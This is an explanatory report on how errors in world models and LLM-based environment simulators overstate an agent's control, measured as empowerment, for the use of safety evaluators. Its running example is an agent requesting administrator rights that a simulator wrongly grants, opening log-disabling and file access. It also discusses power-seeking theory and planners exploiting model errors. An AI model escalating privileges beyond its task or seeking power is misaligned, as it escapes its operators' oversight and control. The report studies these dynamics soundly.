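# Illusory controllability: how errors in learned world models and language-model simulators make agents look more in control than they are

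## What is illusory controllability, and how is control measured?

Illusory controllability is control that an agent appears to have inside a model of its environment but would not have in the environment itself. An agent is any system that picks actions and receives their results, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model with access to software tools. Developers often let agents act inside a model first, because real robots break and real computer systems hold real data. The model then predicts the results of the agent's actions, and its predictions can be wrong.

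Suppose a company is testing an agent that will help run its servers, and a second language model simulates the server. Partway through a task, the agent, which has an ordinary user account, asks for administrator rights. The simulator writes a plausible reply, "granted". The real server would have refused, because ordinary accounts on it cannot raise their own privileges. From then on, the record of the test shows an agent that can create accounts, read other people's files and switch off the logs. Anyone who estimates the agent's control from this record will count those options, though the real server would not have allowed them.

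To measure how much control the word "granted" added, we need a numerical definition of control, and to state that definition we first need a few terms.

### Environments and models of environments

A state describes the environment at one moment. For the server, it is which accounts exist and what each may do. An action is something the agent can choose to do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. The probability that the request makes the agent an administrator is 0 on the real server, but it was evidently much higher in the simulated test.

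In this report, a world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent acts, the environment changes according to its true transition probabilities, and the agent receives a partial observation and updates its beliefs. It also notes that researchers have no consensus on what a "world model" is, and its own definition covers only models of the physical world. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models for robots and vehicles, gives a more practical definition, in which a world model takes the history so far and, optionally, a candidate series of actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment will develop.

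A language-model simulator is a language model that plays the environment by writing the result of each action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes such a simulator, built for training agents, and warns that imitating a real search engine risks feeding the agent fabricated but plausible facts, which the agent later treats as true. An executable environment instead runs code and keeps a stored state, so it checks a request for administrator rights against an actual table of permissions. A sandboxed copy of a server is an executable environment even though no customer uses it. Even if the copy is badly configured, its answer follows from the table, whereas a language model generates text that is likely to come next.

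Wang and colleagues call a model "controllable" only if its predictions respond correctly to interventions. Formally, when two series of actions have different effects, the model should predict different effects. A model that misses a real difference fails this condition, but one that invents a difference can still pass. Inventing a difference violates only their further requirement that the predicted contrast match real transitions held out from training. A predicted difference between two actions whose real outcomes are the same is a spurious action effect, such as the false "granted".

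At least in small worlds, a world model's fidelity seems to depend heavily on getting the effects of actions right. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) reports on 68 world models for two simple tasks, trained on different amounts of data collected by four strategies. In one task, Four Rooms, a model's fidelity as a simulator correlated at 0.979 with the share of the actions' influence it accounted for. The other task, Push-T, scaled similarly, except that as the data grew, controllability levelled off at different levels depending on how the data was collected.

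### Control in bits

The standard measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took from the theory of communication. In that theory a sender chooses a signal, a channel transmits it with more or less distortion, and a receiver tries to recover it. Klyubin and colleagues cast the agent's actions as the signal, the environment as the channel, and the agent's later sensor readings as what arrives. If the readings reveal which action the agent chose, the action made a difference. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the agent's choices could carry into the future:

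E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A the action (or a sequence of several actions), S′ the later state, and p(a) a probability distribution over actions. I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the action provides about the later state. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state before the action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The original definition uses what the agent senses rather than the state itself, but the two are the same when the agent can see the whole state, as in the examples here.

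*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes mutual information as measuring both the variety of achievable outcomes and how far the agent's choice governs them. Control requires both. If an agent has four actions, and each leads to one of four outcomes at random with equal probability, the outcome has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the action removes none of it, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 and the agent has no control, even though the outcomes vary.

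A measure of control must also be causal. A correlation between actions and outcomes in a log is not enough, since a third factor may have produced both. *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), therefore defines the channel by intervention, which means setting the action from outside and observing what follows.

Without noise the formula collapses into counting. Each action has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) remains. Entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and for N equally likely outcomes it is the base-2 logarithm of N. Hence:

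E(s) = log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the simplest case, an agent on an open grid that can step up, down, left or right. The four moves reliably lead to four different squares, so N is 4 and empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent is walled into a single square, all four moves leave it where it was, so N is 1 and empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) states the general rule that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state. But if the walled-in agent's model of the grid leaves out the walls, the model predicts four different squares, and empowerment computed in the model is 2 bits instead of 0.

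Illusory controllability is that excess:

illusory controllability = E(s) in the model − E(s) in the real environment, where the difference is positive

For the walled-in agent, illusory controllability is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. In the server example, the agent first chooses whether to ask for administrator rights, then issues one of eight administrator commands, each of which would change the system in a different way. The real server refuses the request and every command, so all sixteen possible sequences leave the system in the same state, and the agent has 0 bits of control. In the simulator, not asking still leaves the system unchanged, but asking lets the eight commands produce eight different systems. Those nine possible outcomes give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, all because the simulator gets a single word wrong.

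The subtraction makes sense only if both sides start from the same state, allow the same actions over the same number of steps, and use the same rule for telling outcomes apart. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does under a rule that counts the feel of the hand moving, but not under one that counts only which page is now open. Likewise, the real server may log every refused request. If log entries count as part of the state, then asking and not asking have different results, so the agent has some real control, though it matters little for security. The figure of 3.17 bits above holds only if log entries and error messages do not count.

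The parts of this definition appear in a 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues. They wrote that an agent computing empowerment from its own world model gets only an approximation, which the quality of the model can skew, while the actual value depends on the agent's body and its world. Their 2014 paper adds an example of the opposite error, in which an agent that has barely explored a region may assume it is noisy and so underestimate its control there. They also conceded that, beyond qualitative points like this one, there was hardly any theory of how incomplete models affect empowerment.

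A model can also be wrong when the gap is zero. In the open grid, a model that swaps left and right still predicts four different squares for the four moves. Its capacity is therefore 2 bits, which matches the true figure, even though it is wrong about half of the moves. Capacity depends on how many distinct outcomes the actions can produce, not on which action leads to which outcome.

### What an agent could do, does, and prefers

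Empowerment concerns "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does" (Klyubin and colleagues). The formula takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never find. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a lottery to show why this is odd. Some course of action has you buying the winning ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win. Possible control is therefore an upper limit, and a real agent may fall far short of it.

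Exercised control omits the maximum and uses the actions the agent actually takes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) calls this quantity effective empowerment and averages it over the states the agent meets. An agent that always asks for administrator rights and always gets them has 0 bits of exercised control over that choice, though its effect on the server may be drastic, because an action that never varies carries no information.

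An agent's empowerment, however many bits it is, does not show whether the agent prefers to keep its options open. Two agents can have the same possible control over a server even if one always asks for more rights and the other never does. Even the one that asks may not value options for their own sake, if its task was to install a program and installation needs those rights. Evidence of a preference would have to come from choices, such as an agent regularly taking the route that keeps more futures open when another would complete the task equally well. Empowerment can also serve as a goal, which causes confusion. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the advice to an agent that maximises it as "keep your options open". An agent built on that principle would seek options, but computing an agent's empowerment does not give the agent that goal.

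### Why reachable futures count as a sign of power

People who evaluate AI systems for safety care about how much control an agent has because of an old worry that capable agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues formalized this worry by defining the POWER of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions (a reward function assigns a value to each state). If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places to stay picks the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the extra option gives its starting state more POWER.

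They then proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state and survival leads to thousands of others, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward stays alive, even when the reward has nothing to do with the game's score. The theorems concern optimal behaviour in finite, fully visible environments, and they stress that trained agents are rarely optimal. The move that leads to more POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one small counterexample, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

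So evaluators can reasonably look for moves that let an agent reach more futures, and tests that give a model simulated tools often check for something similar. However, the formal definition of POWER takes the transition probabilities as given. If they come from a simulator that grants every request, asking for administrator rights increases the agent's POWER in the simulator but not on the server.

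Counting futures also has a weakness that would remain in a perfect model. Turner and colleagues preferred POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment can rate two states equally when one of them gives the agent more control over the whole course of events. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) later compared empowerment with a capability-based measure of the power of a human whom a robot assists. This measure is based on how likely the person would be to attain each goal they might have, if they tried.

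The paper proves that the ability to attain goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee the ability to attain goals. If a person reliably attains whichever of several goals they pursue, the outcome reveals the goal, and that information can only have come through the person's actions. In the paper's example of high empowerment without this ability, a person has four possible goals and three steps. Under one robot policy, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but cannot reach any of the goals. Eight choices at each of three steps make 512 distinguishable histories, so empowerment is 9 bits. Under the other policy, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all. That makes only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so empowerment is lower under the policy that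 lets the person reach their goals.

This case was constructed. The two approaches agreed better in 50,000 randomly generated situations, where the rank correlation between empowerment and the guaranteed minimum that follows from attainment was 0.58. Those situations favoured agreement, though, because every outcome in them was also a possible goal.

Measuring attainment instead of counting futures would not help evaluators much in a test like the one on the simulated server. If the goal is to become an administrator, the agent attains it in the simulator but never on the real machine, so a wrong model inflates the capability-based measure as well as the count of futures.

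## Which model errors create false control, and which hide real control?

A wrong prediction changes an estimate of control only if it changes how much the predicted outcome depends on the action. Control in bits is the largest value that H(S′) − H(S′ | A) can take. A model therefore creates false control when it predicts different results for actions that really have the same result, or when it leaves out noise that makes the results of different actions harder to tell apart. It hides real control when it predicts the same result for actions whose results differ, or when it adds noise that the environment lacks. The model that swaps left and right is badly wrong but does neither. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to errors in control, because one of two equally inaccurate models can overstate control while the other understates it.

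### Granting what the real environment refuses

A simplified version of the server example has two actions, "request" and "wait", and counts only whether the agent ends up as an administrator. On the real server it never does, so it has 0 bits of control. In the simulator, a request succeeds with probability g, while waiting never does.

Information theorists call this a Z-channel. The signal "wait" always arrives as sent. The signal "request" gets through with probability g, and otherwise its result looks exactly like the result of waiting. *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (2010) gives the capacity of such a channel in terms of p, the chance that the signal fails to get through. With g = 1 − p, the formula becomes:

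C(g) = log₂(1 + g(1 − g)^((1 − g)/g))

The capacity is 0 bits at g = 0, 0.32 bits at g = 0.5, and 1 bit at g = 1. The true capacity is 0 at every g, so all of this is false control.

The middle value is easy to check by hand. When the simulator grants half of all requests, the agent's actions carry the most information if it makes a request 40% of the time and waits 60%. The agent then becomes an administrator in 20% of runs, and an outcome with a 20% chance has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty when the agent waited, but leaves 1 bit when it made a request, because half of requests are granted. Requests happen 40% of the time, so 0.40 bits remain on average. The difference is 0.32 bits.

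Measured in bits, a rare mistaken grant matters much less than a rare mistaken refusal. *Codes for the Z-channel* (2021) notes that the capacity is a convex function of the error rate, so as the error rate falls from one to zero, capacity rises slowly at first and steeply near the end. If the server refuses every request and the simulator wrongly grants one in ten, the simulator creates only about 0.05 bits of false control. If the server grants every request and the simulator wrongly refuses one in ten, the simulator hides about 0.24 bits of real control.

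That is reassuring only if a granted request gives the agent no further options. Suppose again that an administrator can issue one of eight commands, each with a different effect. The second term inside the logarithm is then eight times as large. A simulator that grants half of all requests now creates log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of false control, and one that grants a tenth of them creates 0.39 bits.

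Capacity is also sensitive to errors that barely change an accuracy score. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks among all 100 uniformly at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the maximum puts half of the probability on the one action that differs. The difference in this example is real, but the arithmetic is the same when the difference is a simulator error. If a server refuses 100 different commands and a simulator gets 99 of them right, the simulator is 99% accurate, but the empowerment computed from it is 1 bit when the true value is zero.

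An agent that never issues the wrongly simulated command has no false effective empowerment from the error. Its maximum empowerment, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls potential empowerment, is still wrong by that one bit.

### Counting the same place many times

A model that predicts every step correctly can still overstate an agent's control if it treats one state reached by two routes as two different states.

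On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has five actions, and so 125 possible sequences of three. Many of these sequences end in the same cell. For example, 13 of them, including north, south, stay, return the agent to its starting cell. Only 25 cells lie within three steps, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. If a model predicts a different outcome for every sequence, the empowerment calculated from it is log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits.

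The extra routes should add nothing. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows that in worlds without noise, the best distribution over action sequences reaches every end state equally often, no matter how many routes lead to it.

The false part grows quickly with the number of steps. After ten steps the agent can be in any of 221 cells, which is 7.8 bits, but it has nearly ten million action sequences, which is 23.2 bits. The false part has therefore grown from 2.3 bits to 15.4. The number of sequences multiplies by five with each step, while the number of cells grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

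Salge and colleagues describe the same inflation in an agent whose sensors record every action it has taken. Every action sequence then counts as a different outcome, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences wherever the agent stands. If the agent really has such a record, this is an unhelpful choice of what to count rather than an error. In their maze, true empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells to 5.52 in the most open ones. A model that never predicts two routes ending in the same cell would give 11.6 bits for every cell, which is too high and doesn't distinguish a dead end from a junction.

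Learned models do make mistakes of this kind. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' predicted next turns were valid nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models held a consistent map. Two routes that end at the same intersection allow exactly the same continuations, so a model that accepts different continuations after each has made what the researchers call a compression error. The maps they reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. The models also planned routes poorly once the researchers introduced detours.

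Their paper also defines the opposite mistake, a distinction error, in which a model fails to tell apart two states that differ. A model can do very badly on this measure and still score well on single steps. In one of the paper's examples, a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a "model" that picks one of the seven columns at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board. Because it accepts the same continuations everywhere, it never makes a compression error, but it misses every difference between positions.

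Vafa and colleagues did not calculate empowerment, so the effects of model errors on it are inferred here. Compression errors should increase the number of states that appear reachable and so raise the empowerment estimate, while distinction errors should lower both. If a model makes both kinds of error, the estimate may be too high, too low, or correct by accident.

With a language-model simulator, this problem could arise when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. A real server would return to its original state, apart from its logs. The simulator's transcript still contains both commands, and if they influence its later replies, the simulated server is in effect in a new state.

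Video models make related errors when objects go out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 of them on scenes in which the camera looks away from an object and later returns. In all of them, the object could reappear in the wrong place or state even when the video looked plausible. The effect on estimated control depends on the kind of error. If the object always returns to some default state, whatever happened to it while it was hidden, the model hides control over it. If its state on return depends on the path the camera took, the model creates false control, because moving a real camera would not change the object.

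### Detail that follows the wording, and detail that follows nothing

A language-model simulator has to write a reply to every action, even one that does nothing. Suppose an agent has eight ways to tell a server to wait, such as "wait", "hold on" or "do nothing for now". On the real server, all eight have the same result. In the simulator, "wait" always produces a message that a backup has finished, "hold on" always produces one that a colleague has logged in, and the other six each have their own fixed reply. The eight actions now lead reliably to eight different states, so the agent appears to have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of control.

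Running each phrasing a thousand times would still give those 3 bits, because the phrasing does determine the reply inside the simulator. How often actual simulators behave like this is an empirical question, but more sampling will not correct the error in any simulator that does.

Suppose instead that the simulator adds random detail, picking one of the eight replies with the same chances whichever phrasing the agent used. The replies vary, but the variation doesn't depend on the action, so the true information is 0 bits. An estimate from a limited number of runs will still be above 0, because some replies will by chance follow some phrasings more often.

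The size of this effect is well known. The usual method, called the plug-in estimate, takes the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities and puts them into the formula for mutual information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its average error to a first approximation:

bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats

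Here r is the number of actions, s the number of possible outcomes, and n the total number of samples. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts the result to bits. The error is positive because small samples miss some of the variety in outcomes, and they miss more when they are split up by action. The plug-in method underestimates H(S′) by about (s − 1)/2n and H(S′ | A) by about r(s − 1)/2n. Since the second entropy is subtracted from the first, the result is too large.

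With eight phrasings and eight replies, the formula gives 0.44 bits of false control at ten runs per phrasing and 0.04 bits at a hundred. More sampling therefore shrinks this error toward zero, but it does not reduce the 3 bits from the fixed replies.

Averaging estimates does not remove the bias that comes from basing each one on too few samples. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two simulated neurons that fire in the same way whatever the stimulus. With 100 samples, the neurons seem to carry information about the stimulus, and with 1,000 they seem to carry less. The paper's authors point out that averaging over subjects reduces the random scatter of the estimates but not their bias, because they all err in the same direction. The same should hold for an evaluator who averages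 estimates of control across many states, each based on a few runs.

The bias also does not cancel when an evaluator compares a simulator with the real environment. A real server might answer a set of commands with three messages, while a language model simulating it uses thirty. With the same number of runs on each side, the formula gives a bias more than fourteen times as large for the simulator, so the simulator would look more controllable even if the commands had no effect on which message either one returned.

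Subtracting the expected bias works only when the bias is small. Suppose every random reply contains a new name or number, so that no reply occurs twice. Ten runs of each of the eight phrasings then give 80 different replies. Because each reply follows only one phrasing, the plug-in estimate is the full 3 bits, just as it was for the fixed replies. Adding runs doesn't change this until replies begin to repeat. With 80 outcomes, the bias formula gives a correction of about 5 bits, so the corrected estimate is about −2 bits, which is impossible for mutual information. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) warns that the product (r − 1)(s − 1) is correct only if every combination of the two variables occurs in the data, and here most combinations are missing.

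*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows this in practice. The correction averaged 0.114 bits where samples were plentiful, which hardly mattered, but 3.7 bits where they were scarce, and some corrected values there fell as low as −3.2. The paper also found that more elaborate corrections fail "silently" in the same conditions, whereas a negative value at least alerts the analyst.

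Repeating one phrasing is the simplest way to tell whether a detail in the simulator's reply depends on the wording or is random. If "hold on" brings the same colleague every time, the reply depends on the wording, but if it brings a different one each time, the reply may be random. Repetition cannot show whether a consistent effect is real, because real effects are consistent too.

### Misjudged noise

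Noise in the environment reduces control, so a model that underestimates the noise will overstate control. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor can push left or right, and 25% of the time it slides the wrong way. The robot's capacity is 1 − H(0.25), or 0.19 bits, where H(0.25) is the uncertainty of an event with a 25% chance. If its model predicts that it slips only 5% of the time, the capacity in the model is 0.71 bits, which is 0.52 bits too high. If the robot really slipped 5% of the time and its model predicted 25%, the model would hide 0.52 bits of real control.

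When states are continuous, such as positions or speeds, the amount of noise in a model can determine nearly all of the estimated empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* reports this effect after adding noise to simulated physical systems such as a pendulum. With too little noise, the predicted outcomes of different actions hardly overlap, so they all count as distinct and empowerment is always close to its maximum. Too much noise blurs the outcomes together, and the actions seem to have no separate effects. There was no principled way to set the noise level, so it was chosen for each system by trial and error. Even without model error, high empowerment may not be useful, since Ji and colleagues prove that a state in a continuous environment can have unlimited empowerment while helping an agent arbitrarily little with a new goal.

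A learned model can understate noise when it is used to predict several steps ahead. The 2012 experiments also included a model that learned to predict one step. To look further, the program fed the average predicted state back in as if it were certain and predicted again, which tends to understate the uncertainty of the final state. In a simple system where each step adds an independent error of the same size, the true spread after five steps is √5, or about 2.2, times the predicted spread. The experimenters judged the effect negligible over the three to five steps they needed, but it should matter more over longer sequences.

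The same program was designed to overstate control in states where its predictions were most uncertain. It replaced the calculated empowerment of those states with the highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of action sequences, so that the agent would explore them. The agent that Salge and colleagues described takes unexplored regions to be noisy, so it understates its control there. Both agents have equally little information, and the direction of the error comes from how their designers chose to handle missing information.

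### Taking a sign for a cause

A model may learn the correct probabilities for the people in its training records and still give the wrong answer for an agent, because those people knew things the agent does not. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a farm sprinkler to explain the difference between observing an action and setting it. If you see that a sprinkler has been on for ten minutes, you learn something about the time of year, because the season affects how long it runs, but you learn nothing about the season if you turn it on for ten minutes yourself. Empowerment concerns setting the action, whereas a model trained on records learns what tends to follow the actions people were observed to take.

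Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) work through a minimal example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records omit what the expert was told.

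The model is a perfect predictor of the expert. Before the choice, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model infers that the prize is there, so it predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now suppose an agent that doesn't know where the prize is picks a box at random, and we use the same model to predict the result. The model treats the agent's choice as it would the expert's, so it infers that the prize is in whichever box the agent picks. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 1/2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which carries no evidence about where the prize was. Each location then keeps its probability of 1/2, so the chance of a prize is also 1/2.

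How much false control this creates depends on what we count as the outcome. If the outcome is whether the agent gets a prize, the model predicts a prize whichever box the agent chooses. That prediction is far too optimistic, but it doesn't depend on the action, so the estimated control is 0 bits, which is correct. If the outcome is where the prize is, the model predicts that it will be in whichever box the agent chooses. The estimated control is then 1 bit, even though the prize's location was settled before the agent acted.

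The false "granted" could arise in the same way. If the administrators in the training records asked for higher privileges only when they knew they were entitled to them, nearly every recorded request would have succeeded. A simulator trained on those records would predict success even for an agent that wasn't entitled to the privileges, and g in the Z-channel would be close to 1. This explanation is possible but untested.

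Confounding can also hide control. If half of a company's servers have a fault that a restart repairs, and the administrators know which ones and restart only those, the records will show every server working, whether or not it was restarted. A model trained on these records without data on the fault therefore predicts the same result either way, which implies 0 bits of control. An agent that doesn't know which servers are faulty actually has 0.32 bits, because a restarted server always works and one left alone fails half the time, which is a Z-channel again. On a server known to be faulty, the agent has a full bit of control. In physical systems, the hidden factor may be an object's mass or the friction of a surface. *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that such factors generally make the observed transition probabilities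 differ from those under intervention.

The mistake can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert in the model picked the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent then imitated the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which machine was best. When its model treated the agent's past choices as evidence of which machine was best, the agent settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of these, it played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. When the model treated past choices as interventions, the agent ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

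Losing did not deter the agent because its model treated the agent's own choice of machine 3 as evidence that machine 3 was the best. An expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best as if another machine is. A loss on machine 3 is only a third as likely if it is the best. If the model counts the agent's choice as an expert's, each losing play multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6 × 1/3, or 2. If it counts only the result, a loss correctly divides those odds by three.

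Confounding does not cause this error when the model observes the hidden fact, because seeing an action and setting it then lead to the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible wherever observations reveal enough about the situation. If a simulator's input shows that the agent has an ordinary account, and the simulator uses that information, the administrators' records should not mislead it. More records of the same kind would not help much, though. For the related problem of learning to act from an expert's demonstrations, Ortega and colleagues stress that the difficulty would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of events.

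### Optimism is a different error

Success bias is a model's tendency to predict that an attempt succeeds even when the given action would fail. Several papers on learned models of robots call it optimism bias. It can hide real control even though it makes the agent look more successful. If the predicted success does not depend on the action, the bias lowers the information between action and outcome.

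A robot arm can close its gripper around a cup or on the empty air beside it. Only the first action lifts the cup, so the arm has 1 bit of control over whether the cup rises. If a model predicts a lifted cup in both cases, the arm looks more successful than it is, but it has 0 bits of control in the model because its choice of action doesn't change the predicted outcome.

Suppose the model predicts success for half of the attempts that would really fail, both on the server and with the cup. On the server, requesting and waiting really have the same result. The false successes make their predicted results differ, which raises apparent control from 0 bits to 0.32. A good grasp and a bad grasp of the cup really have different results, so the same error makes the predicted results more alike and lowers apparent control from 1 bit to 0.32. False successes can also leave apparent control unchanged.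 If the agent on the server could also log in with a valid administrator password, it would have 1 bit of real control over whether it became an administrator. Apparent control would also be 1 bit, even if the model wrongly predicted that some unauthorised requests would be granted, because the results of waiting and logging in would still be perfectly distinguishable.

A success rate alone cannot show whether a model overstates or understates control. If the agent uses its two actions equally often, it succeeds in 25% of runs on the simulated server, compared with a true rate of 0%, and in 75% of runs in the model of the robot arm, compared with a true rate of 50%. Both rates are 25 percentage points too high, but the server's simulator overstates control while the robot arm's model understates it.

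## Why does searching for control find a model's mistakes?

An agent that plans inside a model compares the predicted results of many actions and picks the best. An empowerment calculation also takes a maximum, over every way of choosing actions. Both tend to favor actions whose effects the model overstates, because the overstatement makes those actions score higher. A search can therefore produce a large error even when the model's errors are rare or cancel out on average.

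### The best of many estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by their estimated value. In a simple case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect disappointment.

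The disappointment grows with the number of options. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation s, the action that looks best out of 10 equally good ones is overrated by about 1.54s, out of 100 by about 2.51s, and out of 1,000 by about 3.24s. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves, to about 1.25s for 100 actions, because overrating every action by the same amount doesn't change which one looks best.

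When all the actions are equally good, picking an overrated one does no harm, and only the estimate is wrong. The agent's choices get worse when its model predicts some actions more accurately than others. Suppose an agent has ten familiar actions, each worth 1, which its model estimates exactly. It also has 100 unfamiliar actions, each worth 0, which the model estimates with errors of standard deviation 1. The best of the unfamiliar actions appears to be worth about 2.51, so the agent almost always picks an unfamiliar action and gets 0 instead of 1.

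The excess grows slowly because normally distributed errors are rarely larger than a few standard deviations. But a simulator's errors may be rare and large, like the false "granted". If a simulator wrongly grants 1% of the different requests an agent could make, an agent that tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one such error, and an agent that tries 500 has a 99% chance. If the simulator answers consistently, the agent can then repeat the request that worked and have it granted every time.

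The same thing happens when maximising control, measured in bits. Suppose every command on a server succeeds half the time, so the choice of command makes no difference and the true capacity is 0. A model estimates each command's success rate with an independent error of 10 percentage points. With only two possible outcomes, the empowerment calculation puts all its weight on the two commands whose predicted success rates differ most. That gap is typically about 11 points with two commands, 31 with ten, and 50 with a hundred. Centred on 50%, those gaps give about 0.01, 0.07 and 0.19 bits of false control. As with the fixed replies to different phrasings, more sampling would not remove this false control.

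This upward pull is general because capacity is a convex function of the transition probabilities, so the capacity of an average of several channels is never more than the average of their capacities. If a model's errors in those probabilities cancel out on average, its average estimate of capacity is at least as high as the true value. But a model that systematically blurs together the results of different actions can still understate control, because its errors do not cancel.

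### Why longer plans collect more error

Each step in a plan adds a prediction, and so another chance for the model to err in the plan's favour. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which several random walks have an average drift of zero. The walks can represent equally good plans whose predicted values pick up a random error at every step. The expected height of the highest walk is the sum of the premiums from each step, where a step's premium is the average amount by which it raises the maximum.

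With ten plans and independent normal errors, the model overestimates the plan that looks best by 1.54s on average after one step. The second step adds 0.64s, and each later step adds less. After ten steps, the overestimate is about 4.9s. It grows only with the square root of the number of steps because the errors within a plan partly cancel.

A planner that can choose again at every step gains more from errors, because it picks a favourable one each time and the errors no longer cancel. If it has five equally good actions at each step and always takes the most overrated, it gains 1.16s per step, or 11.6s over ten steps. A full search over all action sequences would find a plan that looks at least as good.

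Errors can also cause more errors. Once a plan includes an overrated action, the model predicts the following steps from a state the real environment would not have reached. If the model's training data contained nothing like that state, its later predictions may be even worse. On the simulated server, one false "granted" made eight more commands available.

Measurements of the planning horizon's effect are less clear. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return a model predicted for each executed plan with the return the agent received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans, 2.20 to 2.44 for 20-step plans, and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. Much of this overestimate is unrelated to plan length, because the training method deliberately biased the model's value estimates upward. The 10-step figures also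 pool more models than the others, so the increase may not be due to length alone.

### When more planning makes plans worse

If search exploits a model's errors, more search should sometimes improve a plan's predicted result without improving its real one. Several 2026 experiments found this in planners that choose actions for robots, most of which were simulated.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) separates the two effects by writing a plan's predicted cost as

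predicted cost = true cost − optimism

where a lower cost means that the plan ends closer to its goal. A planner that adjusts its actions to reduce the predicted cost can do so by reducing the true cost or by increasing the optimism, and nothing in the prediction tells it which it is doing. The experiment followed such a planner through up to 90 rounds of adjustment in 720 situations. The predicted error kept falling, while optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The extra rounds mainly improved the model's score, not what happened when the robot carried out the plan.

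More planning can also undo a success. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the planner's final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes a case in which a robot must push a block into position. Two runs differed in only one round of planning, when one updated its plan four times and the other twelve times. The plan with twelve updates had the better predicted score, but that run failed and the other succeeded.

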